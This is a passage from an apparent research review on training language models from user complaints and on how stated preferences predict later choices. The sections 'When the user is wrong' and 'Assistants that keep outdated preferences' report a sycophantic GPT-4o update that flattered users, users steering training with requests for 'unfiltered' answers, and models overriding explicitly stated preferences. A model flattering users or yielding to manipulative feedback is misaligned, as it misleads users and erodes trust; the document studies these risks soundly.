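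They also made pairs for requests that nobody had complained about. The model generated 64 answers to each request, and a reward model that was given the persona chose the best and worst as the pair. Training on these pairs gave a score of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.2% for guided rewrites, but leaving out the persona gave almost the same score, 77.0%. The persona helped more with personalisation, raising that score from 52.7% to 61.0%.

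#### Asking the current model to try again

DRIFT uses the current model to generate a new answer and assumes that it is better than the one that drew the complaint. After training on these pairs, the improved model answers the same requests again, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues argue that this keeps the two answers in each pair different. If a model wrote both, they could become so similar that it would learn very little from them.

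They trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 11,000 complaints. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 7 billion parameters, after two rounds. WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and a language model scores the answers.

| Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 37.7% |
| DRIFT on user complaints | 51.7 | 46.6% |
| The same, but the new answers ignore the complaint | 51.0 | 45.5% |
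| DRIFT on UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 40.5% |

Some of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes from longer answers, and adjusting for length reduces it from about nine points to three. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scored slightly higher on WildBench when trained on UltraFeedback (59.3) than when trained on real complaints (58.3).

In the third row, the model was not shown what the user had objected to, yet it improved almost as much. The most likely explanation is that the answers in WildChat came from early versions of ChatGPT, and Qwen2.5 can usually write better ones without help. DRIFT may mainly teach the model to avoid sounding like an older one. The same explanation fits the failure of SPIN, which treats the old answers that satisfied users as the better answer in each pair. Its WildBench score fell to 37.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SPIN's fixed set of good answers,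 which leaves the model less to learn as it comes to imitate them.

#### Doing without pairs

A third solution is to change the loss function. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents one that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so a complaint can be a training example by itself. The function is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In their experiments with gambles, the typical person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

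KTO measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, r = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and compares this with a reference point z₀. Roughly speaking, z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, the value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

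and training minimises the average of λ − v, with λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones. A developer with far more complaints than praise can raise λ_D to compensate.

DPO and KTO treat mistaken complaints differently. If the model strongly favours an answer that a user called bad, DPO's weight for the pair approaches 1, and training keeps lowering that answer's probability relative to the preferred one. KTO's curve is flat at both ends, so an example that conflicts sharply with what the model has learned has little effect. This is useful if the user was wrong, but KTO may also fail to correct the model's most strongly ingrained mistakes.

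Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which suits conversational data. However, their labels came from curated collections, not from ordinary users' passing remarks. With complaints alone, KTO would make the beef lasagne less likely without teaching the model which recipe should replace it, and no choice of λ can fix that.

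### Learning from the next message directly

Models can often fix an answer once they read the user's objection. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model without a rewritten answer. They take the answer the user received and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each word if it had seen the user's next message.

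Let x be the conversation so far, y the assistant's answer and o the user's next message. The model computes the probability of each token y_i twice, given the tokens before it. The first time it sees only x, and the result is π(y_i). The second time it also sees o, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt", and the result is q(y_i). The difference between their logarithms is the token's *advantage*:

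$$A_i = \log q(y_i) - \log \pi(y_i)$$

If the advantage is positive, training makes the token likelier, and if it is negative, training makes it less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 90% and a comma after it 60%. With the complaint in its context, those probabilities might become 95% and 3%. The advantages would then be about 0.05 for "YES" and −3 for the comma. Training would barely change the probability of "YES" but would discourage the model from continuing after it. DPO would instead treat the whole answer, including "YES", as the worse one.

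The instruction in the second prompt matters because it makes the model treat the user's complaint as advice. If the model treated the complaint only as evidence about which answer came before it, "YES, water is wet" would become *more* probable, because a user is more likely to complain about an answer that ignored her request than about one that followed it.

The formula for the advantage comes from a simple goal: the model without the complaint should behave like the model with it. At each position, the distance to reduce is

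$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)}$$

where v runs over every possible next token. Training holds q fixed. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters gives

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{q(v)} + 1\right]$$

The 1 contributes nothing, because probabilities always sum to 1 and their changes therefore sum to 0. Replacing ∇π(v) with π(v)∇log π(v) leaves

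$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\big[A(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)\big]$$

So moving down this slope raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage. The method is a form of *self-distillation* because the model acts as its own teacher.

#### Gains from 14,000 conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers that users replied to. They trained one of the models again on an equal number of random WildChat conversations. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

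| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B without DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
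| Olmo3-7B with DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B improved most on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse at the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The researchers suggest that a small model is less able to infer what a user's reply implies about its answer, so its teacher is less reliable. That seems plausible for a complaint such as "this doesn't compile", which helps only a model that can find the bug.

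The derivation also assumes that the model learns from its own answers, but older OpenAI models wrote the answers in the data. The improvement doesn't come from copying those answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Self-distillation doesn't require detecting feedback in transcripts, which is unreliable. If a user receives an email draft and then asks "What is 27*4?", the advantages are close to zero because the question contains no information about the email. But the method doesn't distinguish complaints from changes of mind. If the renter writes "No, two bedrooms" because her partner has decided to move in, the model would learn that it should have looked for two bedrooms from the start.

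### Does the complaint itself help?

All these methods improve models, but the comparisons with DRIFT and UltraFeedback suggest that what users say may contribute little. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 requests at a time and trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate them. Only some of the new answers took account of the user's complaint. They also tried KTO on the original answers, using praise and complaints as labels.

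The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short two-part questions, while the requests in WildBench are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues didn't use the same WildBench scoring prompt as Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of WildBench scores aren't comparable.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
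| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on the original answers | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but clearly lowered scores on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With LMSYS data, using complaints again lowered both WildBench scores and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

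One possible reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that WildBench requests tend to state clearly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The training data would encourage such guessing. In the vegan pasta example, the new answer would be vegan even though the original request didn't ask for that. A model that imitates many such answers learns to add things nobody asked for.

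#### The reply: judges miss real fixes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback is useful but the tests don't measure its benefit. They took 1,000 real complaints and had Gemini 3 Flash revise each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision dealt with the user's objection. It found that 89% of revisions did so with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

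Next, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which revision was better overall, without showing it the complaint. It usually preferred the one written without feedback. In 215 cases, the first check had found that only the revision written with feedback resolved the problem, yet Gemini picked that revision in just 34% of them. If judges are this unreliable, we can't conclude from low benchmark scores that feedback is useless.

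They also ran a version with known errors. They started with 500 good answers to hard questions, made four damaged copies of each, and wrote complaints to match. One damaged database command, for example, deleted all the users instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the answers when the complaint said how to fix the error, compared with 86.3% with no complaint. Complaints that only named the problem helped less, and a bare "Wrong" helped least, raising the repair rate by about three percentage points.

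The judge was only slightly more accurate here. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, it preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. Yet it could recognise the same errors in isolation, choosing the original over the damaged answer at least 96% of the time. This is probably because two revisions also differ in wording and layout, and the more polished one can distract the judge.

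#### How far the reply succeeds

The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the check measures whether a revision addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisers had read the complaint. A model told to use lentils will use them more often than a model that wasn't told. The result shows that Gemini can follow corrections, but not that the corrected answers were better in other respects or that the users were right.

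The check also agreed poorly with people on real complaints. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for real ones, based on 63 cases. If 80% of the check's verdicts and 80% of the human reader's were "resolved", for example, they would agree in 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed in about 76%. Each of the 215 cases depends on two such verdicts, one for each revision, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be cases where the other revision really was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation on real data.

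The experiment with known errors avoids most of these problems, and it shows that a strong judge often misses a real fix. Other studies also find that judges reach different verdicts when they know what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues compared answers written with and without the user's complaint. Their reward model preferred the answers written with it in 19% of LMSYS cases when the complaint was left out of the model's input, and in 48% when it was included. Even at 48%, the answers that used the complaint had no advantage, so hiding the complaint from the judge can't be the whole explanation.

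Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model either. Their filter, which uses Gemini to select complaints that apply to everyone, accepted only 47.9% of the complaints. A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. A complaint can help fix one answer and still be a bad lesson for future requests. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter, so perhaps half of their examples taught the models one person's wishes as if they were everyone's. That alone could account for much of the drop on WildBench.

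Other results also suggest that selecting complaints matters at least as much as how a method uses them. Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a method that made pairs in which the current model wrote both answers, but saw the complaint only when writing the better one. Training the 7-billion-parameter model this way on all the available complaints lowered its WildBench score from 48.7 to 46.2. Shi and colleagues built similar pairs, discarded those whose better answer didn't suit the user, and saw clear improvements. The studies differ in other ways, but Jin and colleagues' results without filtering also suggest that selection matters this much.

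### When the user is wrong

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the assistant says Canberra, and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." A rewrite guided by this feedback might say Sydney, and DPO would then train the model to prefer that answer. KTO would make the correct answer less likely without specifying a replacement. DRIFT would probably do less damage, because the new answer would usually say Canberra too, and the pair would differ mainly in wording. With self-distillation, if the model switches to Sydney after reading the objection, training teaches it to say Sydney even when no one has objected.

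A model that tells people what they want to hear is *sycophantic*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explained in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

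OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. A thumbs-up shows that someone was pleased, often because the answer was good, but people are also pleased when an assistant agrees with them. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is evidence that training on ratings carries a risk, but not of how large that risk is.

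Written complaints carry a similar risk, and some users exploit it deliberately. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I prefer your answers to be unfiltered." They therefore add the instruction "The response should be safe" when GPT-4 or a smaller model writes the better answer for WildFeedback. They also use OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. They admit that these precautions aren't foolproof, and neither is aimed at harmless falsehoods such as the claim about Sydney.

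The filters that Jin and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues use are better suited to false complaints. If a user wrongly says "No, it's Sydney" about the capital of Australia, a reward model that scores this fact correctly should rate the rewrite below the original, and the pair would be discarded. Gemini should likewise classify the correction as one that would not improve the answer for other people. But both filters work only where the filtering model can already answer the question correctly. Where it can't, it has no good way to distinguish a mistaken user from an expert, whose corrections would teach the model being trained the most.

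Leaving out praise avoids rewarding answers the assistant should have refused to give. DRIFT uses praise only indirectly, in its 491 warm-up pairs. Wang and colleagues checked that DRIFT did not make the model noticeably more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers. Those checks don't measure whether the model became more willing to agree with a false claim.

Self-distillation may be especially easy to manipulate because it changes the model so quickly. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' tests, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers. After 50 replies from this user, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 replies, and the model soon followed. This helps users whose tastes change, but a user who kept insisting on something false or harmful might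 change the model just as fast. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts at manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's next message, so that the model has grounds for rejecting bad advice. A developer could test that idea by adding false complaints to the training data and checking whether the model still names Canberra as Australia's capital.

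## Whether people later keep to what they refused

Preferences are less fixed than facts, and someone who tells an assistant "never a ground-floor flat" may sign for one a month later. Even a system that detects and weighs refusals well will predict badly if the person doesn't keep to them. Psychologists and market researchers were studying this problem long before conversational assistants became common.

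### Limits that people break

Market researchers estimate preferences with *conjoint analysis*, a survey method in which people rate or choose between products described by their attributes. To shorten the interview, some surveys first ask which levels of an attribute, such as a particular price or brand, are unacceptable, and then leave out products that have them. Green, Krieger and Bansal warned against this in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (1988), after finding that people did not reliably reject options with levels they had called completely unacceptable.

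*An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis* (Mehta, Moore and Pavia, 1992) tested whether these declarations help to predict choices. One test used Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program that picks its questions based on earlier answers. A model that removed every option with an unacceptable level predicted worse there than one that kept those options and gave the level a low value. But the second model predicted only as well as an ordinary weighted sum that ignored the declarations, so asking people for their deal-breakers had not improved prediction.

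Sawtooth Software, which makes the program, advises its customers to avoid the question because respondents are too willing to rule things out. It suggests that customers who still ask it also collect held-out choices and use them to tune how heavily an unacceptable level counts.

A limit can be soft without being meaningless. Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, lets people exceed their stated limits at a cost in utility. In a simple version, each unit beyond the limit carries an extra penalty:

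$$u(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k - \sum_k \lambda_k \max(0,\; x_k - c_k)$$

Here c_k is the stated maximum for attribute k, and λ_k is the penalty for each unit above it. If λ_k is zero, the limit has no effect, and as λ_k grows, the limit becomes a deal-breaker.

Suppose the renter says that 40 minutes is the longest commute she will accept. As before, each minute costs her £12, but each minute beyond 40 now adds a penalty of £20. Flat G, at £1,600 and 25 minutes, scores −1,900. A flat 50 minutes away loses £600 for the journey and £200 for exceeding her limit, so she would choose it over G only if the rent were below £1,100. Without the penalty, she would choose it at any rent below £1,300. Her limit therefore lowers the rent she would accept for this flat by £200 a month, but an assistant that hid every flat beyond 40 minutes would hide some that she would have taken.

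As with logs of dislikes, such filtering would also hide the evidence, because the renter could never break her limit. The share of people who break their limits in a survey likewise depends on the options in the survey, since few will do so if nothing beyond the limit is attractive.

### Picking one option and ruling one out

A renter with two flats left can say which one she wants or which one to drop. Dropping one means keeping the other, but *Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) found that the two answers are not equivalent. Shafir gave people pairs of options, one "impoverished" (average in every way) and one "enriched" (with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks). In the best-known problem, people acted as jurors in a custody case. One parent was unremarkable. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot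 of work travel. Half the participants decided which parent should get custody, and half which should be denied it.

| Problem | Chose the enriched option | Rejected the enriched option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of a child | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Holiday resort | 67% | 48% | 115% |

If the two questions measured the same preference, each total would be about 100%. Instead, a majority of one group awarded custody to the enriched parent, and a majority of the other group denied custody to the same parent. Shafir proposed that people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, so they give more weight to advantages in the first task and to drawbacks in the second.

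Replications have given this explanation little support. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems showed an effect like the original, two showed the opposite and four showed none. The overall effect was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in the original data. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, tested only the custody problem and found a small effect in the opposite direction.

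Chandrashekar and colleagues did find support for a different idea, *accentuation*. People pay more attention to the differences between options when choosing than when rejecting, so they favor the option that is better overall more often when asked which to pick than which to reject.

The two explanations have different consequences for combining "pick one" data with "rule one out" data. In the original custody results, one group favoured the enriched parent and the other group favoured the other parent, so a model would need separate weights for choosing and rejecting to fit both. Accentuation is easier to handle. Suppose 75% of people pick the better flat, but only 65% keep it when asked which to drop. Most people in both groups still favour the same flat, and the formula of Jeon and colleagues can fit both groups with the same weights and a β about 1.8 times as large for choices as for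 rejections. The newer evidence therefore favours pooling the two kinds of data, with a separate β for each.

The form of the question may still matter for some products. *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives* (Laran and Wilcox, 2011) cites earlier work in which rejection tasks made people favour indulgent options over virtuous ones, and another study in which people spent more when asked to give up options than when asked to choose them. An assistant that asks "Which of these extras could you do without?" might therefore sell more extras than one that asks "Which would you like?" A record of the answer should include the question and the options shown.

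### How giving reasons can change a choice

An assistant can learn far more from a reason such as "too expensive" than from a bare refusal, if that is the real reason. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that asking people for their reasons can change their preferences.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts at a consumer magazine had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others simply rated the jams. The ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 among students who gave no reasons and at 0.11 among those who did. These correlations measure agreement with experts, which differs from knowing one's own taste, because a student may like a jam that the experts ranked low.

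A later experiment avoids this objection by measuring how people felt about their choices. In *Introspecting about Reasons can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous poster. Of the students who had first explained what they liked and disliked about the posters, 36% took a humorous one, compared with 5% of the rest. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the rest.

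Wilson's explanation is that people mention the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to match. It may be easier to say why a poster is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with. Similarly, a renter can easily name rent and commuting time, but may struggle to explain why a flat feels gloomy. If the assistant asks "Why not?" after every refusal, she may talk herself into caring more about rent than she will once she has moved in.

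In these small studies, researchers asked people to analyse their reasons, so the results are weaker evidence about a two-word complaint that someone volunteers. Researchers could easily test the difference by having an assistant ask for reasons in a random half of searches, then asking renters some months later whether they like where they live.

Reasons can also be accurate but too general to predict much. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. People who prioritised an attribute favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but not individual answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight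 in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, so this preference seems to last beyond one exchange, at least on average.

Explanations that a model makes up for people's choices appear less reliable than the people's own. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had a language model explain choices between answers and turned its explanations into features. When the researchers scored those features without knowing the choices, using them made predictions 1.4 points worse.

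### Does refusing something make people like it less?

Once the renter has refused flat A, she may start to think less of it, which would make her more likely to refuse it again. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s with the *free-choice paradigm*. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The traditional explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good and so persuade themselves that it wasn't so good.

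Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person seldom values two items exactly equally even when she gives them the same rating. Her choice gives further information about which one she likes more, and her second rating will tend to agree with that choice.

Suppose a group of people all give flats A and B a 6. Half of them really value A at 6.5 and B at 5.5, and the other half the reverse. If each person chooses the flat she values more 80% of the time, the average true value of the chosen flats is

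$$0.8 \times 6.5 + 0.2 \times 5.5 = 6.3$$

and the average for the rejected flats is 5.7. A second round of ratings will therefore show a gap of 0.6 points where the first showed none, although every person values both flats exactly as she did before.

Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between their ratings also widened in favor of the item they later chose, so the choice can't have caused the change.

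The objection undermined decades of studies, but it also suggested a better design. Researchers can measure the gap in both orders and subtract the gap that appears when the choice comes last, which leaves the real effect of choosing. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the statistical problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

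In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols, so their choices could not reflect what they liked. People still rated a destination more highly after learning that they had "chosen" it. The effect disappeared when a computer made the choice for them.

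So choosing probably changes preferences, though by less than the older studies suggested. Most of this evidence concerns the gap between a chosen item and a rejected one, not the effect of turning down a single offer. When the renter refuses flat A and keeps looking, she has no chosen flat to defend. An assistant checking whether she now likes flat A less also has to avoid the error Chen and Risen identified. If she rated the flat 6 and then refused it, a later rating of 5 may only mean that the 6 was too high.

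### Different answers to the same question

People often answer the same question differently when asked again later, even if they made no choice in between. Nandi (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, studied people's stated willingness to take financial risks. In a national US survey, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. In a laboratory study, a third of people changed their answer by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 10 after six months.

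Nandi then gave seven language models 800 real household profiles and changed nothing but the risk answer. When the answer changed, the share of savings that the models recommended putting into stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of unreliable measurements, suggests pulling each answer towards the average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \rho\,(\text{answer} - \text{average})$$

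The *reliability* ρ is 1 if the answers contain no random error and 0 if they are entirely random error. With an average of 5 and a reliability of 0.35, an answer of 9 becomes an estimate of 6.4. Nandi calculated that this kind of discounting would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller, if the models normally treat the answer as fully reliable. The same correction would suit a refusal on a single occasion, but not a deal-breaker. Telling the models that the answer was unreliable had a similar drawback, because they then advised clients unwilling to take any risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%.

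### How often life events change preferences

Some changes in people's answers reflect real changes in preference. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

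This is a strict criterion for change, and it excludes events that shifted only one preference. But the figure includes any change in ratings after an event, whatever the cause, and Nandi's results suggest that some ratings would have changed anyway. The participants had also picked preferences they thought the event might affect. An assistant that hears about a planned trip or a new hobby should therefore usually keep what it knows about the person and look for the particular preferences that the event makes doubtful.

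For example, suppose the renter has corrected the assistant by saying that she wants a flat close to her office. If she later mentions that her employer is closing the office and everyone will work from home, that correction no longer makes sense, even though she has not withdrawn it. Her limit on rent may not change.

### Assistants that keep outdated preferences

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, but the conversation about an event never stated the new preference. In one case, a user who liked Socratic discussion became a chief executive and began to want direct frameworks. The model had to choose the reply that suited her best from five options, one of which matched her old preference.

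Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8% correct. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. For every model, the outdated option accounted for more than a quarter of mistakes, the share expected if mistakes were random. Ten models scored below the 20% that guessing would give, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the conversation history.

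Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so their errors didn't come simply from losing track of a long conversation. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Searching the history for relevant messages didn't help, because a message about a new job doesn't mention discussion styles. However, the generator decided how each event changed the user, and a real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable guesses.

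A larger study tested nine models on 27,720 items and included people for comparison. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), the models were almost always right when the user stated that a preference had changed. When an event only implied the change, the models were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time and people 93.3%. On the least ambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%. Barlark is an AI-written site summarizing the research paper second-hand, so its figures need more caution than the HorizonBench results. If they are correct, the human scores show that the events did imply the new preferences, which answers the main objection to HorizonBench.

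In the same account, models that correctly reasoned about what an event meant for the user were no more likely to act on it than models that had not. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation rather than an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but it also made the models more likely to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. A developer who changes the prompt to get models to act on their reasoning should therefore also check for such overrides, using events that don't affect the preference in question.

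Older or smaller models can return a user's old preference even when she announces that it has changed. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first prefers to learn visually, then says that she prefers reading, and later mentions that the visual preference is out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the final question made Qwen2.5-7B return the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never returned it in either condition. A memory system that stores "no longer wants to live near the office" could cause the same error in a weak model, so it is safer to remove the old entry from what the model sees and keep it in a separate history.

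An assistant can ask the user about a change like this. In a scripted test, Nandi had the models ask one clarifying question when a client's risk answer changed. If the client corrected the new answer, the average swing in the recommended share of stocks fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, but if the client confirmed it, the models still changed their advice. The renter's assistant could likewise ask, "Now that you'll be working from home, do you still want to be near Croydon?"

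## Tests of conversational data against later choices

People sometimes accept what they said they would refuse, but a stated limit that someone keeps three times out of four may still improve predictions of her choices if it adds information missing from her behavioural log. To find out, researchers have to compare predictions with people's later choices. Benchmark gains after training on complaints can't settle this, because a language model, not a user, usually picks the better answer in those tests.

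### What a fair test needs

Suppose a listings site wants to know whether the renter's objections help predict which flats she will enquire about next month. It needs *held-out choices*, which she makes after the conversation and the site withholds from the model. Predicting the flat she agreed to view during the chat would prove little, because the transcript contains the answer.

The site also needs a baseline from her own log. If she had opened 30 listings before she spoke to the assistant, and nearly all of them cost less than £1,700, the site could already guess that £1,900 was too much, so her "too expensive" would be redundant. If the baseline instead used no information, or only data on the average renter, the site would overestimate how useful the conversation was.

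Finally, the site has to make its predictions twice, once with the full transcript and once with a copy that leaves out her objections. Comparing the log alone with the log plus the whole conversation wouldn't show what the objections add, because she also told the assistant that she wants one bedroom and works in Croydon. The copy also has to leave out any reply from which a model could work out an objection, such as "Here's something cheaper" after "too expensive".

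During the test, the site should keep showing her some flats of the kind she refused, so that she has a chance to choose one.

Two measures recur in these studies. *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the renter enquires about two flats out of five, there are six ways to pair a flat she enquired about with one she didn't. A model that scores the first flat higher in five of the six pairs has an AUC of 0.83. The measure depends only on the order, so a model can have an AUC of 1 and still be badly wrong about how many flats she will enquire about.

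*NDCG* measures how close a ranking comes to the best possible order, with more weight on the top places:

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best order}}$$

Here g_i is the value of the item in place i, and k is the number of places counted. If three films are worth 4, 1 and 0 to someone, the best order scores 4 + 0.63 = 4.63. Swapping the top two gives 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, so the NDCG is 3.52 / 4.63 = 0.76.

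### Promises in a game

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of what people say with what they have done before. It uses records of a game in which 42 students at a Chinese university each played six rounds against each of five AI agents. In every round, the student and the agent each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got two points each. If only one defected, the defector got three points and the other got none. If both defected, neither got any. The students could talk to the agent before choosing, and did so in 984 of the 1,260 rounds.

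Eight open-weight language models then predicted the students' choices from different combinations of past decisions and dialogue. The researchers tested the models on each student's last four games, 1,008 rounds in total, so that every student already had a game on record.

| What the models saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Earlier decisions by the student and the agents | 0.80 |
| Dialogue | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.79 |

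The dialogue alone was informative, but it mostly duplicated the record of decisions. Once the models had a record, changing how much dialogue they saw made no detectable difference in any of 18 comparisons. Adding a record to the dialogue helped in all 12 comparisons. The study could have missed a small benefit from the dialogue, since it had only 42 students and the 95% interval for the record alone runs from 0.76 to 0.85.

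Adding dialogue also greatly changed which rounds the models predicted correctly, which the averages don't show. In 646 of the test rounds, the student had said what they were about to do. The table compares predictions from the current game's decisions with predictions that also used the round's dialogue.

| Rounds with a stated decision | Accuracy without dialogue | Accuracy with dialogue |
|---|---|---|
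| Student kept to it (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke it (176) | 65% | 17% |
| All | 73% | 74% |

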